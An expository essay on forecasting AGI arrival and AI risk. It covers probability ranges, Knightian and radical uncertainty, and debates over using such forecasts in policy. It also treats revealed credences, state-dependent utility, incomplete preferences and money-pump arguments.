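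One could score both ends of the range and publish both results. If AGI arrives by 2035, the range scores 0.16 to 0.49, which clearly beats the 0.81 of someone who said 10%. But someone who said 45% scores 0.30, which falls between the range's two scores, so we can't tell which forecast did better. It will often be impossible to rank an adviser who always gives ranges against one who gives single numbers.

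The theorem doesn't show that the adviser is wrong to give a range, because her evidence might be thin whether or not anyone can grade her. But the range makes her harder to hold to account. An adviser who wanted to avoid blame could give wide ranges for years, and no single score would both expose her and treat an honest colleague fairly.

### Why 30% and not 29%?

A forecaster who gives a range still has to choose exact ends for it. If her range starts at 30%, she has apparently been able to choose between 29% and 30%, even though she can't choose between 42% and 43%. If giving one exact number overstates what she knows, giving two would seem to overstate it even more.

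She could say that the ends of her range are vague too, and use a set of possible ranges, but that set also needs a boundary, and so on. She could instead weight each committee member by how credible it seems. But if she weights the three members in the earlier table equally, their figures for 2035 average to 44%, and if she acts on that average, she is back to using a single probability. The philosopher Jon Williamson thinks one should stop the regress of ranges at the first step, with a single probability.

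Peter Gärdenfors and Nils-Eric Sahlin suggested in 1982 that a person rank probabilities by how reliable they are and ignore those below some threshold of reliability. They illustrated this with three tennis matches. In one you know that the players are evenly matched, in another you have never heard of either player, and in the last you know that one is much better but not which. You might say 50% for all three. But in the first match only figures near 50% are reliable, while in the last the most reliable figures are near 0% and 100%, and 50% is among the least reliable. The ranking captures this difference, which a single number misses. The threshold can vary with the circumstances, but somebody still has to set it.

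The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the more practical answer that a set of probabilities is a model of someone's belief, and a model should be as detailed as its purpose requires. One can ignore the moon when calculating the path of a cannonball but not when calculating the tides, and even for the tides one can leave out Venus. On this view, the ends of the range are only approximate, which is acceptable in a useful simplification. A defender of exact credences could say the same about 42%, so the reply works only if the range does something that 42% can't, such as distinguishing the urn's red balls from its black ones.

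Where a forecaster sets the ends of her range also affects how fast she can learn. If she starts with a range of 0% to 100%, no ordinary evidence will ever change it, because a probability of 0% stays at 0% and probabilities close enough to 0% barely move. So she must leave out some extreme probabilities. Suppose she starts at 1% to 99% and sees evidence ten times as likely if the claim is true. Her lower end rises to about 9%. Had she started at 0.1%, it would have risen only to about 1%. The choice between 0.1% and 1% therefore makes a large difference to what she believes after years of evidence.

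The funder's decisions can also depend on where her range begins and ends. With a range of 30% to 60%, maximality permitted three options, and the worst-case rule favoured the mixed portfolio. If she lowers the upper end to 49%, long-term research ranks first under every probability in the range, and all three rules recommend it. She therefore has to explain why she takes seriously the view that AGI by 2035 is more likely than not, and whether thin evidence is a good enough reason to let that view change what she funds. She doesn't have to defend 60% against 59%, because that difference doesn't affect her decision.

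## The case for leaving probabilities out of policy

Some writers don't mind if companies and researchers make forecasts about AI timelines, but would keep those forecasts out of public policy. A funder who acts on a probability range of 30% to 60% is spending money that people gave her to spend, whereas a minister who acts on it might forbid companies to publish their models. Anyone harmed by the ban can fairly ask where the figures came from, and these writers think nobody could give a good answer.

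### Knight, Keynes and radical uncertainty

The idea that some chances can't be calculated is a century old. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Knight (1921) points out that you can work out the chance of a six on a perfect die by reasoning alone. You can't do that for the chance that a building will burn down, but an insurer can count the fires among similar buildings. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge his factory can do neither, because there aren't enough similar decisions to count, so he has to rely on what Knight calls an estimate.

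Knight separated measurable risk from uncertainty because businesses can remove risk by grouping cases. A champagne maker can't tell which bottles will burst, but he knows roughly what share will, so he treats the loss as a fixed cost. Nobody can do this with the arrival of AGI, because there are no other cases to group it with.

Knight's manufacturer forms an opinion about how likely his own estimate is to be right, and acts on it. Knight thought it "fatally misleading" to call this an objective probability, but he said that estimates differ from insurers' figures only in degree. Even with no similar factories to count, one can look at how often the manufacturer has been right before, at least within some field. Knight thought employers judge and pay managers largely on this basis. Forecasters who publish their track records are asking to be trusted on the same basis.

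Keynes (1937) argued in *The General Theory of Employment* that there is no scientific basis for calculating the probability of some events. His examples included the prospect of a European war, the price of copper in twenty years and the obsolescence of a new invention. "We simply do not know," he wrote. He did not count roulette as uncertain in this sense, and he thought the weather only moderately so. Because people still have to act, they behave as if they had calculated the probabilities. They assume that the present is a good guide to the future, that existing opinion has summed up the prospects correctly, or that the majority knows better. Keynes warned that views with so little basis can change suddenly and violently. A minister who adopts the median of published AGI forecasts is also trusting the majority, and if the forecasters have been copying each other, she has less evidence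 than she thinks.

In *Radical Uncertainty* (2020), the economists John Kay and Mervyn King, a former governor of the Bank of England, distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. Uncertainty is *resolvable* if you can look up the answer or know the probabilities, as in roulette. Otherwise it is *radical*, and often you don't even know what kinds of thing might happen. *Radical uncertainty* (2020), an article about the book from the accountancy body ACCA, quotes their concession that probabilities are indispensable for some problems, though not for most decisions in business or politics.

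In a summary of the book, King describes President Obama's meeting with CIA advisers in 2011 about whether to raid the house where they believed Osama bin Laden was hiding. One adviser was 95% sure that bin Laden was there. Others said 80%, and some went as low as 40% or 30%. Obama later complained that these probabilities "disguised uncertainty". King thinks Obama would have done better to start by asking, "What is going on here?"

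This seems a poor argument against stating numbers. If all the advisers had said "probably" or "possibly", Obama might not have learned how much they disagreed, and he would have had less reason to ask what the most confident one knew. But he couldn't tell from the figures alone whom to believe.

King and Kay also note that nobody knew enough to give a probability to a virus emerging from Wuhan in December 2019. But a health minister didn't need that probability to decide how many masks to store. Four influenza pandemics began between 1918 and 2018, which suggests roughly a one in three chance of another in any ten years, and even this rough estimate would have helped her. She could make it only because there had been earlier pandemics to count.

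### Narayanan and Kapoor's argument

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, apply this kind of scepticism to AI in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They discuss the chance that AI causes human extinction, not when AGI will arrive. They start from the principle that a liberal state shouldn't limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A forecaster whose number supports a ban on releasing open AI models therefore owes people an explanation, unlike someone who gives odds on a horse race. They consider three ways to justify such a number.

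A forecaster could estimate a probability as a car insurer does, by counting past events in a reference class, meaning a set of similar cases. For car accidents, the choice of class might change the answer by 20%, which insurers can tolerate. The right class for Greece leaving the euro is less clear, though an analyst could try failed negotiations or withdrawals from treaties. For extinction by AI, people have tried extinct animals, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor think these cases provide no evidence about whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

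A forecaster without past cases could argue from a theory, as scientists do for asteroids. Astronomers have seen thousands of small impacts and can extend the relation between size and frequency to large ones that nobody has seen. Scientists can also estimate, partly from nuclear test data, how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests worldwide. Combining the two gives a probability of catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor know of no comparable theory for AI. Some forecasters assume that AGI needs about as much computation as a human brain, but that assumption is much shakier, and it doesn't settle whether people would lose control of AGI.

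That leaves the forecaster's own judgement, and forecasters' judgements differ widely. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts and superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records, spent months trying to persuade each other. The median expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. A quarter of the experts said 12% or more, and a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures at least a hundred times smaller than that. Few people changed their minds. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues again found a wide gap in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a follow-up with 22 participants. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the reasons tournament forecasters gave and found mostly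 speculation that anyone might offer.

They don't think track records can settle who is right. If someone with a good record of forecasting elections announced that aliens would land within a year, you wouldn't believe her. They also make a statistical argument about rare events. Suppose forecaster F always gives the true probability, and G does the same except that it never goes below 1%. The two forecast different sets of events, whose true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1. G's habit worsens its Brier score so little that it would take about a trillion forecasts to show reliably that F is better. So a person who says 1% when the true probability is one in a million could still have an excellent record.

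They go too far in concluding that nobody could ever detect such overestimates. They need a trillion forecasts mainly because F and G are answering different questions, so luck outweighs the small difference in skill. If both answer the same questions, their scores differ only on events below 1%, and a similar calculation gives something like 100,000 forecasts. Asking only about rare events would take even fewer. Suppose G gives 1% to each of 300 unrelated events whose true chance is one in a million. Almost certainly none will happen, but if 1% were right, the chance of none happening would be only about one in twenty. This test would reveal G's habit of overestimating, but showing that the same habit explains what G says about extinction would take a further argument.

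Narayanan and Kapoor worry most about what governments do with the numbers. If officials multiply even a 1% risk by billions of deaths, the expected loss is large enough to justify stopping AI development, and that decision then depends on a figure no method supports. Officials may also misread the figures. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor think an optimist's estimate would be about a thousand times lower.

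### From extinction to arrival dates

AGI has no good reference class either, as Davidson found when he had to choose between past research projects. But there is much more evidence about when it might arrive than about whether it would kill everyone. Researchers regularly measure how much computation AI companies use, how fast algorithms improve and what the systems can do. These measurements can change a forecast a great deal, as they did when Crox updated Cotra's model. Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint about extinction forecasts, that almost nothing could change a forecaster's mind, therefore doesn't apply to forecasts of when AGI will arrive.

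In the asteroid example, astronomers combine a trend, which relates the size of impacts to their frequency, with a threshold, the size that would cause a catastrophe. AGI forecasters have reasonable data on trends but no measured threshold, because nobody knows how much computation AGI needs or which test result would show that it had arrived. The minister can use trends to see how fast AI is improving, but she still has to rely on somebody's judgement to get from there to 42% by 2035.

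The problem with rare events largely disappears, since 42% isn't a tiny probability. If an adviser kept saying 42% about things that happen 5% of the time, her error would be clear after a few dozen questions. Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that forecasters are biased, because people who think AI will change the world are more likely to study it and then spend time with others who agree. This could bias predicted dates too, but a forecaster who is always too early will at least see those dates pass without the event.

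Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of AI milestones, which they call "more achievable and meaningful", and they count a good record on such questions as evidence of skill. But they worry that the questions are ambiguous. In 2024 more than 1,300 people on Metaculus, a forecasting website, collectively gave a 96% chance that machines would reach "intelligence parity" with humans before 2040. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with that estimate, but the question defined parity by performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science, which they thought too weak a standard to mean much for policy. A minister who read only the headline could have concluded that AGI was almost certain by 2040.

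How much justification a forecast needs depends on its use. Narayanan and Kapoor say that a forecast need not convince every reasonable person if a government is only using it to prepare for something like economic disruption. To them, a disputed 42% could support a retraining programme but not a ban on open models. One might object that a government also takes a contested position when it decides not to restrict AI, and that if it is wrong, people who never agreed to take the risk will suffer. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the burden of proof falls on those who want to limit freedom, but this is a political view that reasonable people can also reject.

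A commenter on their essay argues that the danger from AI has no baseline that leaves out human choices, because AI exists only if people build it. By contrast, one can estimate the danger from asteroids while ignoring any human attempt to deflect them. AI arrival dates also depend on what people decide, so a minister considering limits on computing power should ask for one forecast with the limits and another without.

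### Answering for a forecast

Defenders of forecasting reply that people who call a risk "negligible" are also making a forecast, but one that nobody can score. Numbers also let others see how opinion changes. In the winter of 2021 to 2022, commentators disagreed about whether Russia would invade Ukraine. The combined Metaculus forecast for an invasion before 2023 was 34% in mid-December, 45% on 28 January and 70% on 11 February. Russia invaded on 24 February.

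Forecasters can get some of this benefit for AGI by linking the distant date to something nearer. Suppose two advisers give AGI by 2035 chances of 42% and 10%. They name a milestone, such as an AI completing a specified year-long engineering project before 2029, and each states what she would conclude from it:

| | Chance of the milestone | AGI by 2035 if it happens | AGI by 2035 if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
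| First adviser | 80% | 45% | 30% |
| Second adviser | 10% | 40% | 6.7% |

If the milestone happens, the advisers will nearly agree about 2035, and their Brier scores for the milestone will be 0.04 and 0.81. If it doesn't, the advisers will still disagree widely about 2035, and their scores will be 0.64 and 0.01. Either way, the minister will learn something about their judgement years before 2035. Knight had in mind this sort of record of one person's judgements within a fairly definite field.

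This answer is good where the milestones are closely connected to AGI but weak on extinction, where Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that skill at forecasting milestones carries over.

### Possibilities outside the model

In *What are the odds?*, Grossi (2025) gives a reason to distrust ranges as well as single numbers. He discusses a model by Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne in which AI destroys humanity only if four safeguards fail. Scientists might hit a barrier before AI becomes extremely powerful, or humanity might ban the research. If neither happens, the AI's goals might still be harmless, or people might detect and disable dangerous systems. If each safeguard has an even chance of working when the earlier ones have failed, the chance of doom is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%.

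This figure depends on how one describes the safeguards. Suppose half of the methods for detecting dangerous AI rely on other AI having harmless goals. Those methods are useless exactly when people need them, so Grossi cuts the chance that detection works from 50% to 25%. The chance of doom then rises to 0.5³ × 0.75, or about 9.4%.

The more serious difficulty is that humanity might survive in some way that nobody has thought of. Adding a fifth safeguard to stand for all such ways, with an even chance of working, halves the original 6.25% chance of doom to about 3.1%. But if that fifth safeguard turns out to be four separate ones, each with an even chance of working, the figure is 0.4%, and nobody knows how many there are. Grossi concludes that we probably can't give doom a number or a range, only a figure conditional on the unknown part.

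That may be too strong. If the original four figures are right, an extra safeguard can only lower the chance of doom, so that chance must lie between 0 and 6.25%. Grossi would answer that the unknown safeguards might affect the known ones, in which case the four figures aren't reliable either.

Someone who multiplied the chances of overcoming each known obstacle to AGI by 2035 would have the same trouble, since she would miss the obstacles and shortcuts that nobody has noticed. Extending a trend partly avoids this, because past growth in AI capabilities already reflects the surprises that researchers met. But she would have to assume that the coming years will bring a similar mix of surprises, which is the first of the habits Keynes described.

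### Inside-view and Knightian norms

The AI researcher Richard Ngo thinks people often argue over such probabilities because they disagree about what a stated probability should include. In *Communicating effectively under Knightian norms* (2023), he describes two ways of stating one. Under *inside-view norms*, people report what their own model of the world implies. Under *Knightian norms*, they first adjust for the chance that their model has gaps they can't see. For example, someone who can't imagine humans and aliens ever cooperating may still put the chance at 10% or 30%, because she doesn't fully trust her imagination.

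Suppose a speaker following inside-view norms says there is a 90% chance that AI will kill everyone. A listener who follows Knightian norms assumes that the 90% already allows for gaps in the model, so he hears a claim to almost superhuman foresight. They argue about whether anybody can predict the future that well and never discuss the speaker's reasons. Ngo says this kept happening in his debate with Yudkowsky. It could easily happen with dates too. A forecaster might say "85% by 2032" because her model of computing growth implies it, though she would say 60% if she included the chance that the model is wrong. A minister who doesn't know this could mistake the 85% for her overall estimate and plan around it.

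Ngo advises people to describe their models instead of the world, for example by saying that they see very few plausible ways to survive. If they do give a number, they should say whether it includes doubts about the model. He thinks the best explicit answer would have three parts, such as 40% for AGI by 2035, 25% against and 35% for what the model doesn't cover. Lohn's belief and plausibility separate out ignorance in a similar way. People tend to shorten the answer by adding the 35% to whichever side they think doesn't have the burden of proof. A forecaster with these numbers says 40% when asked whether AGI will arrive by 2035, but may say 25% when asked whether it will fail to arrive. Her answers add up to only 65%, which is incoherent if she means both as ordinary probabilities.

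Some of the disagreement is substantive. A commenter told Ngo that some people think probabilities are the wrong way to reason about a new technology, however carefully the speaker labels the number. Other commenters pointed out that doubting a model doesn't make its subject safer, just as doubting a timeline doesn't have to mean expecting a later one. One was more worried because AI is hard to predict, and people may struggle to control something whose development keeps surprising them.

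### The safe uncertainty fallacy

Alexander calls the opposite reaction the "safe uncertainty fallacy" in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023), a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. The fallacy is to argue that because nobody can predict what will happen, everything will be fine. Alexander says people did this for years with AI timelines. He replies that when you have no idea when something will happen, it sometimes happens soon.

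He was answering the economist Tyler Cowen, who had argued that nobody foresaw what the printing press or fossil fuels would do. Cowen called extinction from AI a distant possibility, like every other future one might imagine, and thought society should go ahead. Alexander looked for a stronger version of the argument and rejected three:

- Major inventions have never wiped out humanity, so the starting probability should be very low. But one could also say that more intelligent human species have always replaced their predecessors, which would make it very high.
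- Extinction is only one of perhaps a hundred possible outcomes, so it gets 1%. But then anyone could reduce the danger by thinking of more outcomes.
- Nobody has proved that AI will cause extinction, so we should treat the chance as zero. Alexander compares this with doctors who dismissed human-to-human spread of the new coronavirus because there was "no evidence" yet.

He also imagines a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth. Nobody would know what it was going to do, and nobody should find that reassuring.

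Narayanan and Kapoor don't commit the fallacy in this simple form. They say that governments should act, and that policies should suit a range of risk estimates and be "on balance helpful even if the risk is negligible". In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute, they make reducing uncertainty one of two main goals of policy. The other is resilience, which they define as "the capacity of a system to deal with harm" (quoted in Austin ML Journal Club's 2025 summary). According to Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, they oppose only safety laws they see as overly aggressive, such as the bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024, and not laws against present harms.

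"AI as Normal Technology" describes what it calls the median outcome but doesn't try to quantify probabilities. It is hard to call an outcome the median without some view of how likely the better and worse ones are. To its credit, the paper offers predictions that could show whether AI is behaving like a normal technology, so people will be able to check part of its argument.

But Narayanan and Kapoor come close to the fallacy in two places. In 2024 they claimed that restricting AI development was unnecessary and would probably *increase* the risk of extinction. A commenter replied that the uncertainty applies to their claim too. If nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how they know which policies would raise it. Their 2025 essay is more careful, at least as the critique *AI is Not Normal Technology* outlines it. It claims that drastic measures make things worse *if* AI turns out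 to be a normal technology.

Policymakers who leave out probabilities can also go wrong by requiring policies to help even if the risk is negligible. For AGI timelines, this would mean choosing only measures that are worthwhile even if AGI is a century away. Suppose a safety programme costs 1 unit and saves 100 if AGI arrives by 2035, but saves nothing otherwise. It fails this test because it would be a waste if AGI came late. Yet its expected savings exceed its cost whenever the chance of AGI by 2035 is above 1%. A minister who rejects it because "nobody knows" is treating an unknown probability as a very low one, which is the mistake Alexander describes.

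The commenter suggested also asking whether a policy helps if the risk is high. Some measures will pass both tests, and a minister can adopt them without settling the probability. If a measure passes only one, she needs either a view about the probability or a rule about who bears the burden of proof. Narayanan and Kapoor have such a rule for measures that limit freedom, so they can reject a ban on open models without claiming that the danger is small. The rule gives them much less reason to reject the safety programme, which costs money but does not restrict anyone.

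## Whether behaviour reveals a probability anyway

The safety programme's expected savings exceed its cost unless the chance of AGI by 2035 is 1% or less. If the minister cares only about costs and savings, her decision to reject it seems to make sense only if she puts the chance that low, even if she insists that she has no view about when AGI will arrive. If every decision commits people to figures like this, nobody can keep probabilities out of policy, and even people who say "I don't know" have a probability they haven't stated.

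Such a figure is an **implied probability**, the credence that would make a person's choices sensible, given what she values. Yudkowsky thinks everyone who plans has implied probabilities, because planning involves giving some futures more weight than others. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* he writes that people "display probability-estimating behavior whether you like to acknowledge that or not". He says he has never tried to force a median year out of his own brain, but he doesn't offer this as an excuse, because he must still have some implicit distribution. If his conduct fits no distribution, he adds, he must be acting incoherently and defeating his own aims. His admission that he acts like someone with a median well before 2050 follows from the same view.

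Even if sensible conduct always fits some distribution, it might fit a great many, and then it wouldn't tell anyone what the median is.

### A declined doctorate

Suppose that at the end of 2026 a researcher turns down a five-year doctorate and starts work immediately. The doctorate would be worth 10 to her if transformative AI does not arrive within those five years, and nothing if it does. The immediate work is worth 4 either way. If *p* is her credence that transformative AI arrives within five years, the doctorate has an expected value of 10(1 − *p*), which is below 4 only if *p* is above 0.6.

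An observer has therefore learned that her credence is above 0.6, but 0.61 and 0.99 fit her choice equally well. He has also had to assume what each option is worth to her. Suppose her job is in AI safety, and she values it at 8 if AI comes early because the work would matter most then. The job's expected value is now 8*p* + 4(1 − *p*), which exceeds the doctorate's when *p* is above 6/14, or about 0.43. If the observer missed this, he would conclude that she expects AI within five years, when she may think it more likely not to come by then.

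Further choices can narrow the bounds. Suppose she also declines a post on a crash project worth 5 if AI arrives within five years and nothing otherwise. If her job is worth 4 either way, her credence must be below 0.8, so it lies between 0.6 and 0.8.

Her choices can also conflict, but an observer can't tell whether they do without knowing what she values. If the crash project would have been worth 8 to her in the early case, declining it for a job worth 4 implies a credence below 0.5, and no credence is both below 0.5 and above 0.6. This looks like the incoherence Yudkowsky has in mind. But if her job is also worth 8 in the early case, it is at least as good as the crash project whatever happens, so declining the project is consistent with any credence. Her two choices together then fit any credence above 0.43.

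### Ramsey and Savage

The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey worked out how to get both credences and values from choices in his 1926 essay "Truth and Probability". He thought of a belief as something that guides action, so a person who goes to the station is in effect betting that the train will run. He didn't want to rely on money bets, because an extra pound means less to people the more they have, and some people like or dislike gambling itself.

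Ramsey started instead with a claim that the person doesn't care about for its own sake, such as that a coin will land heads. Suppose she would rather spend a year in Rome than in Oslo, but doesn't mind whether she gets Rome on heads and Oslo on tails or the other way round. Her credence in heads must then be one half. An outcome she likes as much as this gamble lies halfway between Rome and Oslo in value, and by finding more halfway points in the same way, Ramsey could place every outcome on one scale.

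Once her values are on a scale, her preferences determine her credences. If she is indifferent between a sure outcome worth *v* and a gamble worth *a* if some claim is true and *b* if it is false, her credence in the claim is (*v* − *b*)/(*a* − *b*). A researcher who is indifferent between the job, worth 4, and the doctorate, worth 0 if the claim is true and 10 if it is false, has a credence of (4 − 10)/(0 − 10), or 0.6.

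Savage developed the idea into a full theory in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). He described the world as a set of possible states, such as AGI arriving in 2031 or not arriving this century, and an act as anything that leads to a definite outcome in each state. His main assumptions about a person's preferences were:

- She can compare any two acts, either preferring one or finding them equally good, and her comparisons are consistent, so that if she prefers X to Y and Y to Z, she prefers X to Z.
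- If two acts lead to the same outcome in some states, it makes no difference to her choice between them what that shared outcome is (the *sure-thing principle*).
- She ranks outcomes the same way whichever state they occur in.
- Which of two events she would rather bet on doesn't depend on the prize.
- She can divide the possibilities as finely as she likes, for instance by adding the results of a long series of coin tosses.

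Most people violate the sure-thing principle when they bet on Ellsberg's urn. If the ball is yellow, both bets pay nothing in the first choice, and both pay $100 in the second. Under the principle, changing that shared payment should not affect which bet a person prefers, but it reverses most people's preference.

Savage proved that anyone who meets all his assumptions acts as if she assigned one probability to every event and a value to every outcome, and always chose the act with the highest expected value. An observer could find her probability for AGI by 2035 using a wheel with 100 equal segments. He lets her choose between a bet that wins a prize if AGI arrives by then and a bet that wins the same prize if the wheel stops on one of a chosen number of segments. If she prefers the AGI bet to a bet on 41 segments, but prefers a bet on 43 segments to the AGI bet, her probability is between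 41% and 43%. A wheel with more segments would narrow that range.

The observer would need to see far more choices than anyone makes. More importantly, the conclusion holds only for people who meet the assumptions, two of which are especially doubtful for AI timelines.

### When AI changes what things are worth

The wheel measures her credence only if the prize is worth the same to her with AGI as without it. Ticket prices have the same problem, and the error can be large. Suppose she is equally willing to buy or sell, for $0.30, a ticket that pays $1 if AGI arrives by 2035, with all payments made at the end of that year. If she buys it, she gains $0.70 if AGI arrives by then and loses $0.30 if it doesn't. If a dollar with AGI is worth *k* times as much to her as a dollar without it, her credence *p* satisfies 0.70*kp* = 0.30(1 − *p*).

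| Value of a dollar with AGI, compared with one without | Credence that fits a price of $0.30 |
|---|---|
| Twice as much | 18% |
| The same | 30% |
| Half as much | 46% |
| A quarter as much | 63% |

More bets of the same kind wouldn't show which row is correct, because a person described by any of these rows would accept and refuse exactly the same bets. Savage's method gives 30% only because it assumes the second row. Economists call values that vary with the state of the world *state-dependent utility*.

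The mathematician Robert Aumann put this problem to Savage in a letter in 1971. A man loves his wife and knows that she has an even chance of surviving an operation. He can bet on her survival or on a coin landing heads, and either bet pays $100 if he wins. He bets on his wife because the money would be almost worthless to him without her. An observer who followed Savage's method would conclude that he thinks she will probably live. Savage accepted that the difficulty was real but defended his way of describing outcomes, and was prepared to say that he wouldn't mind being hanged if it did no damage to his health or reputation.

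Savage's proof uses acts that combine any outcome with any state. If we treat "a dollar in a world with AGI" and "a dollar in a world without it" as different outcomes, one of those acts gives a dollar in a world with AGI when AGI hasn't arrived. Nobody can offer a person that act, so nobody can observe what she would choose.

The observer could ask what she would pay for the ticket if she knew that the chance was exactly 50%. If she said 33 cents, a dollar would be worth about half as much to her with AGI as without it, and her credence would be 46%. But this method relies on her answer to a hypothetical question, and if the observer trusts such answers, he could simply have asked for her credence.

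### The same choices on another scale

Even if an observer knew exactly what the researcher valued, her choices would not show that she thinks in probabilities. The philosopher Lyle Zynda pointed out in 2000 that one can describe the same preferences with degrees of belief that break the laws of probability. Suppose her credence in early AI is 0.7, so the doctorate has an expected value of 3, while the job is worth 4 whether or not AI comes early. One of Zynda's alternatives multiplies each probability by 9 and adds 1, so belief runs from 1 to 10. Under that description, she believes to degree 7.3 that AI will come early and to degree 3.7 that it won't.

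To evaluate an option on this scale, she multiplies each payoff by her degree of belief that she will get it, subtracts the payoff, and adds up the results. The doctorate scores 10 × 3.7 − 10 = 27, and the job scores (4 × 7.3 − 4) + (4 × 3.7 − 4) = 36. Every option scores nine times its usual expected value, so she makes the same choices.

This matters little to the minister, who can convert 7.3 back into 0.7 as easily as Fahrenheit into Celsius, but it does matter to anyone who thinks behaviour proves that a person has a probability in her head. Christopher Meacham and Jonathan Weisberg argued in 2011 that theorems like Savage's can neither establish what a person's degrees of belief are nor show that those degrees ought to obey the laws of probability. One of their reasons is that real people's preferences break the theorems' axioms. If "credence" is defined as whatever number the theorem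 produces, behaviour reveals it by definition, but that number needn't have anything to do with how confident the person is.

### Options she cannot rank

Savage's first assumption includes **completeness**, the requirement that a person can compare any two options. In 1962 Aumann called it perhaps the most questionable axiom of utility theory and developed a version of the theory without it. In that version, one can still assign numbers to options that agree with all of a person's preferences, but many different sets of numbers will do, and a higher number no longer means that the person prefers that option. In 1986 the economist Truman Bewley dropped completeness from a theory like Savage's and got a *set* of probabilities. In his theory, a person prefers one act to another only if every probability in the set favours it, as the committee members did under maximality.

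As Thornley (2023) explains in *There are no coherence theorems*, a person can prefer neither of two options without finding them equally good, so completeness can't be taken for granted. If you are indifferent between two pots of $10, adding a dollar to either pot will make you prefer it. But if you can't choose between a Fabergé egg and your long-lost wedding album, adding a dollar to the egg probably won't settle it. Thornley calls this lack of preference a *preferential gap*.

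The researcher could be in either position. If her credence in early AI is exactly 0.6, the doctorate and the job are both worth 4, and even the smallest pay rise should lead her to take the job. If her credence is a range from 0.5 to 0.7, the doctorate is worth anything from 3 to 5, so raising the job's value from 4 to 4.5 leaves her still undecided.

Failing to respond to a small improvement doesn't prove that there is a gap in someone's preferences. Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025), in *Small amendment arguments*, derive the conditions of rationality under which such cases reveal incomplete preferences. A person who breaks those conditions might be indifferent between the job and the doctorate both before and after the pay rise, even though she prefers more pay to less. They also argue that such cases needn't make rational choice impossible, and are arguably a problem only if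 the preferences are complete.

She will end up choosing either the job or the doctorate. But if she picks arbitrarily, an observer would infer a credence above 0.6 from her taking the job and one below 0.6 from her taking the doctorate, even though her beliefs would be the same either way.

### Money pumps

Someone with gaps may act in ways that fit no single probability. Yudkowsky's charge that such conduct is self-defeating requires a reason to think the person loses something by it. The usual reason is a **money pump**, a series of trades that leaves her worse off in some way she cares about and better off in none, even though she knew all the offers in advance. The Dutch book argument is similar but uses inconsistent betting prices.

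In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), the philosopher Johan Gustafsson illustrates the idea with a job offer in 1955. You have a contract as a full professor at $5,000, but you would rather be an assistant professor at $6,000, so you bribe the dean with $20 to switch. You prefer being an associate professor at $5,500 to being an assistant professor, because it has more prestige for slightly less pay, and you prefer being a full professor to being an associate professor for the same reason. After two more $20 bribes, you have your first contract back and are $60 poorer.

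If you foresaw this, you would stop after the first trade. But Gustafsson has a version that also works on people with foresight. The dean first offers to let you keep your professorship and make no further offers if you pay him $20. If you refuse, he will offer you the associate post, and if you refuse that, the assistant post, which you would accept. Knowing this, you would take the associate post when he offered it, because you prefer it to the assistant post. But you would rather keep the professorship and lose $20 than be an associate professor, so you pay him now. You could have kept the professorship for nothing by refusing all three offers.

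Preferences that run in a circle therefore look like a mistake. Gaps in preferences are harder to exploit. Suppose the researcher can't rank the doctorate against the job, and still couldn't if the doctorate's stipend were slightly lower. She might swap her doctoral place for the job, and then swap the job for the same place at the lower stipend. Neither swap goes against her preferences, and together they lose her money for nothing, but she didn't have to make the second swap.

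Thornley suggests a policy of never choosing anything worse than an option you have already turned down. Under this policy, she would have kept the job after giving up the place at the full stipend. She wouldn't have acted against any preference, since she never preferred the place at the lower stipend to the job. Thornley argues that the policy protects her from every money pump for completeness, provided that her strict preferences are transitive, she knows the offers in advance, and she can predict her own later choices.

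Gustafsson would say that she is letting a sunk cost influence her. By the time of the second swap, the place at the full stipend is gone, and only the options still open should matter. (Elga assumed much the same about Sally's second bet.) She can't then rule out making the second swap, so Gustafsson thinks she should avoid the first. His general rule is that she should not put herself where a later choice could leave her worse off and none could leave her better off. He uses this caution to build a pump that she can't escape. Suppose she has the doctoral place and knows that a trader will make four offers, each only if she refuses the one before:

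1. She pays $100 and keeps the place.
2. She pays $200 and keeps the place.
3. She swaps the place for the job.
4. She swaps the place for the job and pays $100.

None of these sums is enough to make her prefer the place to the job, or the job to the place, so she might accept or refuse the fourth offer. Refusing the third is therefore risky, because she could end up with the job and $100 less, and can't end up with anything she prefers to the job. So she would accept the third offer. At the second, she might pay $200 or go on to take the job. Refusing the first is therefore risky too, because she could end up paying $200 instead of $100 and can't get anything she prefers. So she pays $100 for a place that she could have kept for free.

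The weak point is the caution. If she knows that she will refuse all four offers, she has no reason to pay for protection against her own later choices. Gustafsson replies that his argument doesn't depend on what she expects to do, and that a rule binding her later choices would again make them depend on something other than the options still open. But people often do take account of options they have turned down, and this seems sensible. Someone who can't decide between renting and buying, and has turned down a flat at £300,000, isn't confused if she refuses an identical one at £305,000 because she could have had the first.

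Thornley's broader claim is that no theorem shows that people waste something they value unless they act as if maximising expected utility. Savage's theorem shows only what follows from his axioms. The *complete class theorem* comes closer, because it shows that a policy avoids such waste exactly when it maximises expected utility under some probability distribution. But it assumes complete and transitive preferences. Gustafsson's money-pump arguments for the other axioms also assume completeness, and he argues in *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy* that the one for transitivity fails if incomplete preferences are permissible.

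A commenter on *There are no coherence theorems* objected that every theorem has assumptions, and that an English summary can't list them all. He proved a small theorem showing that anyone immune to money pumps must avoid circular preferences, but conceded that its set-up assumed completeness. In the end, he and Thornley agreed on the facts but not on whether other writers had made a serious error.

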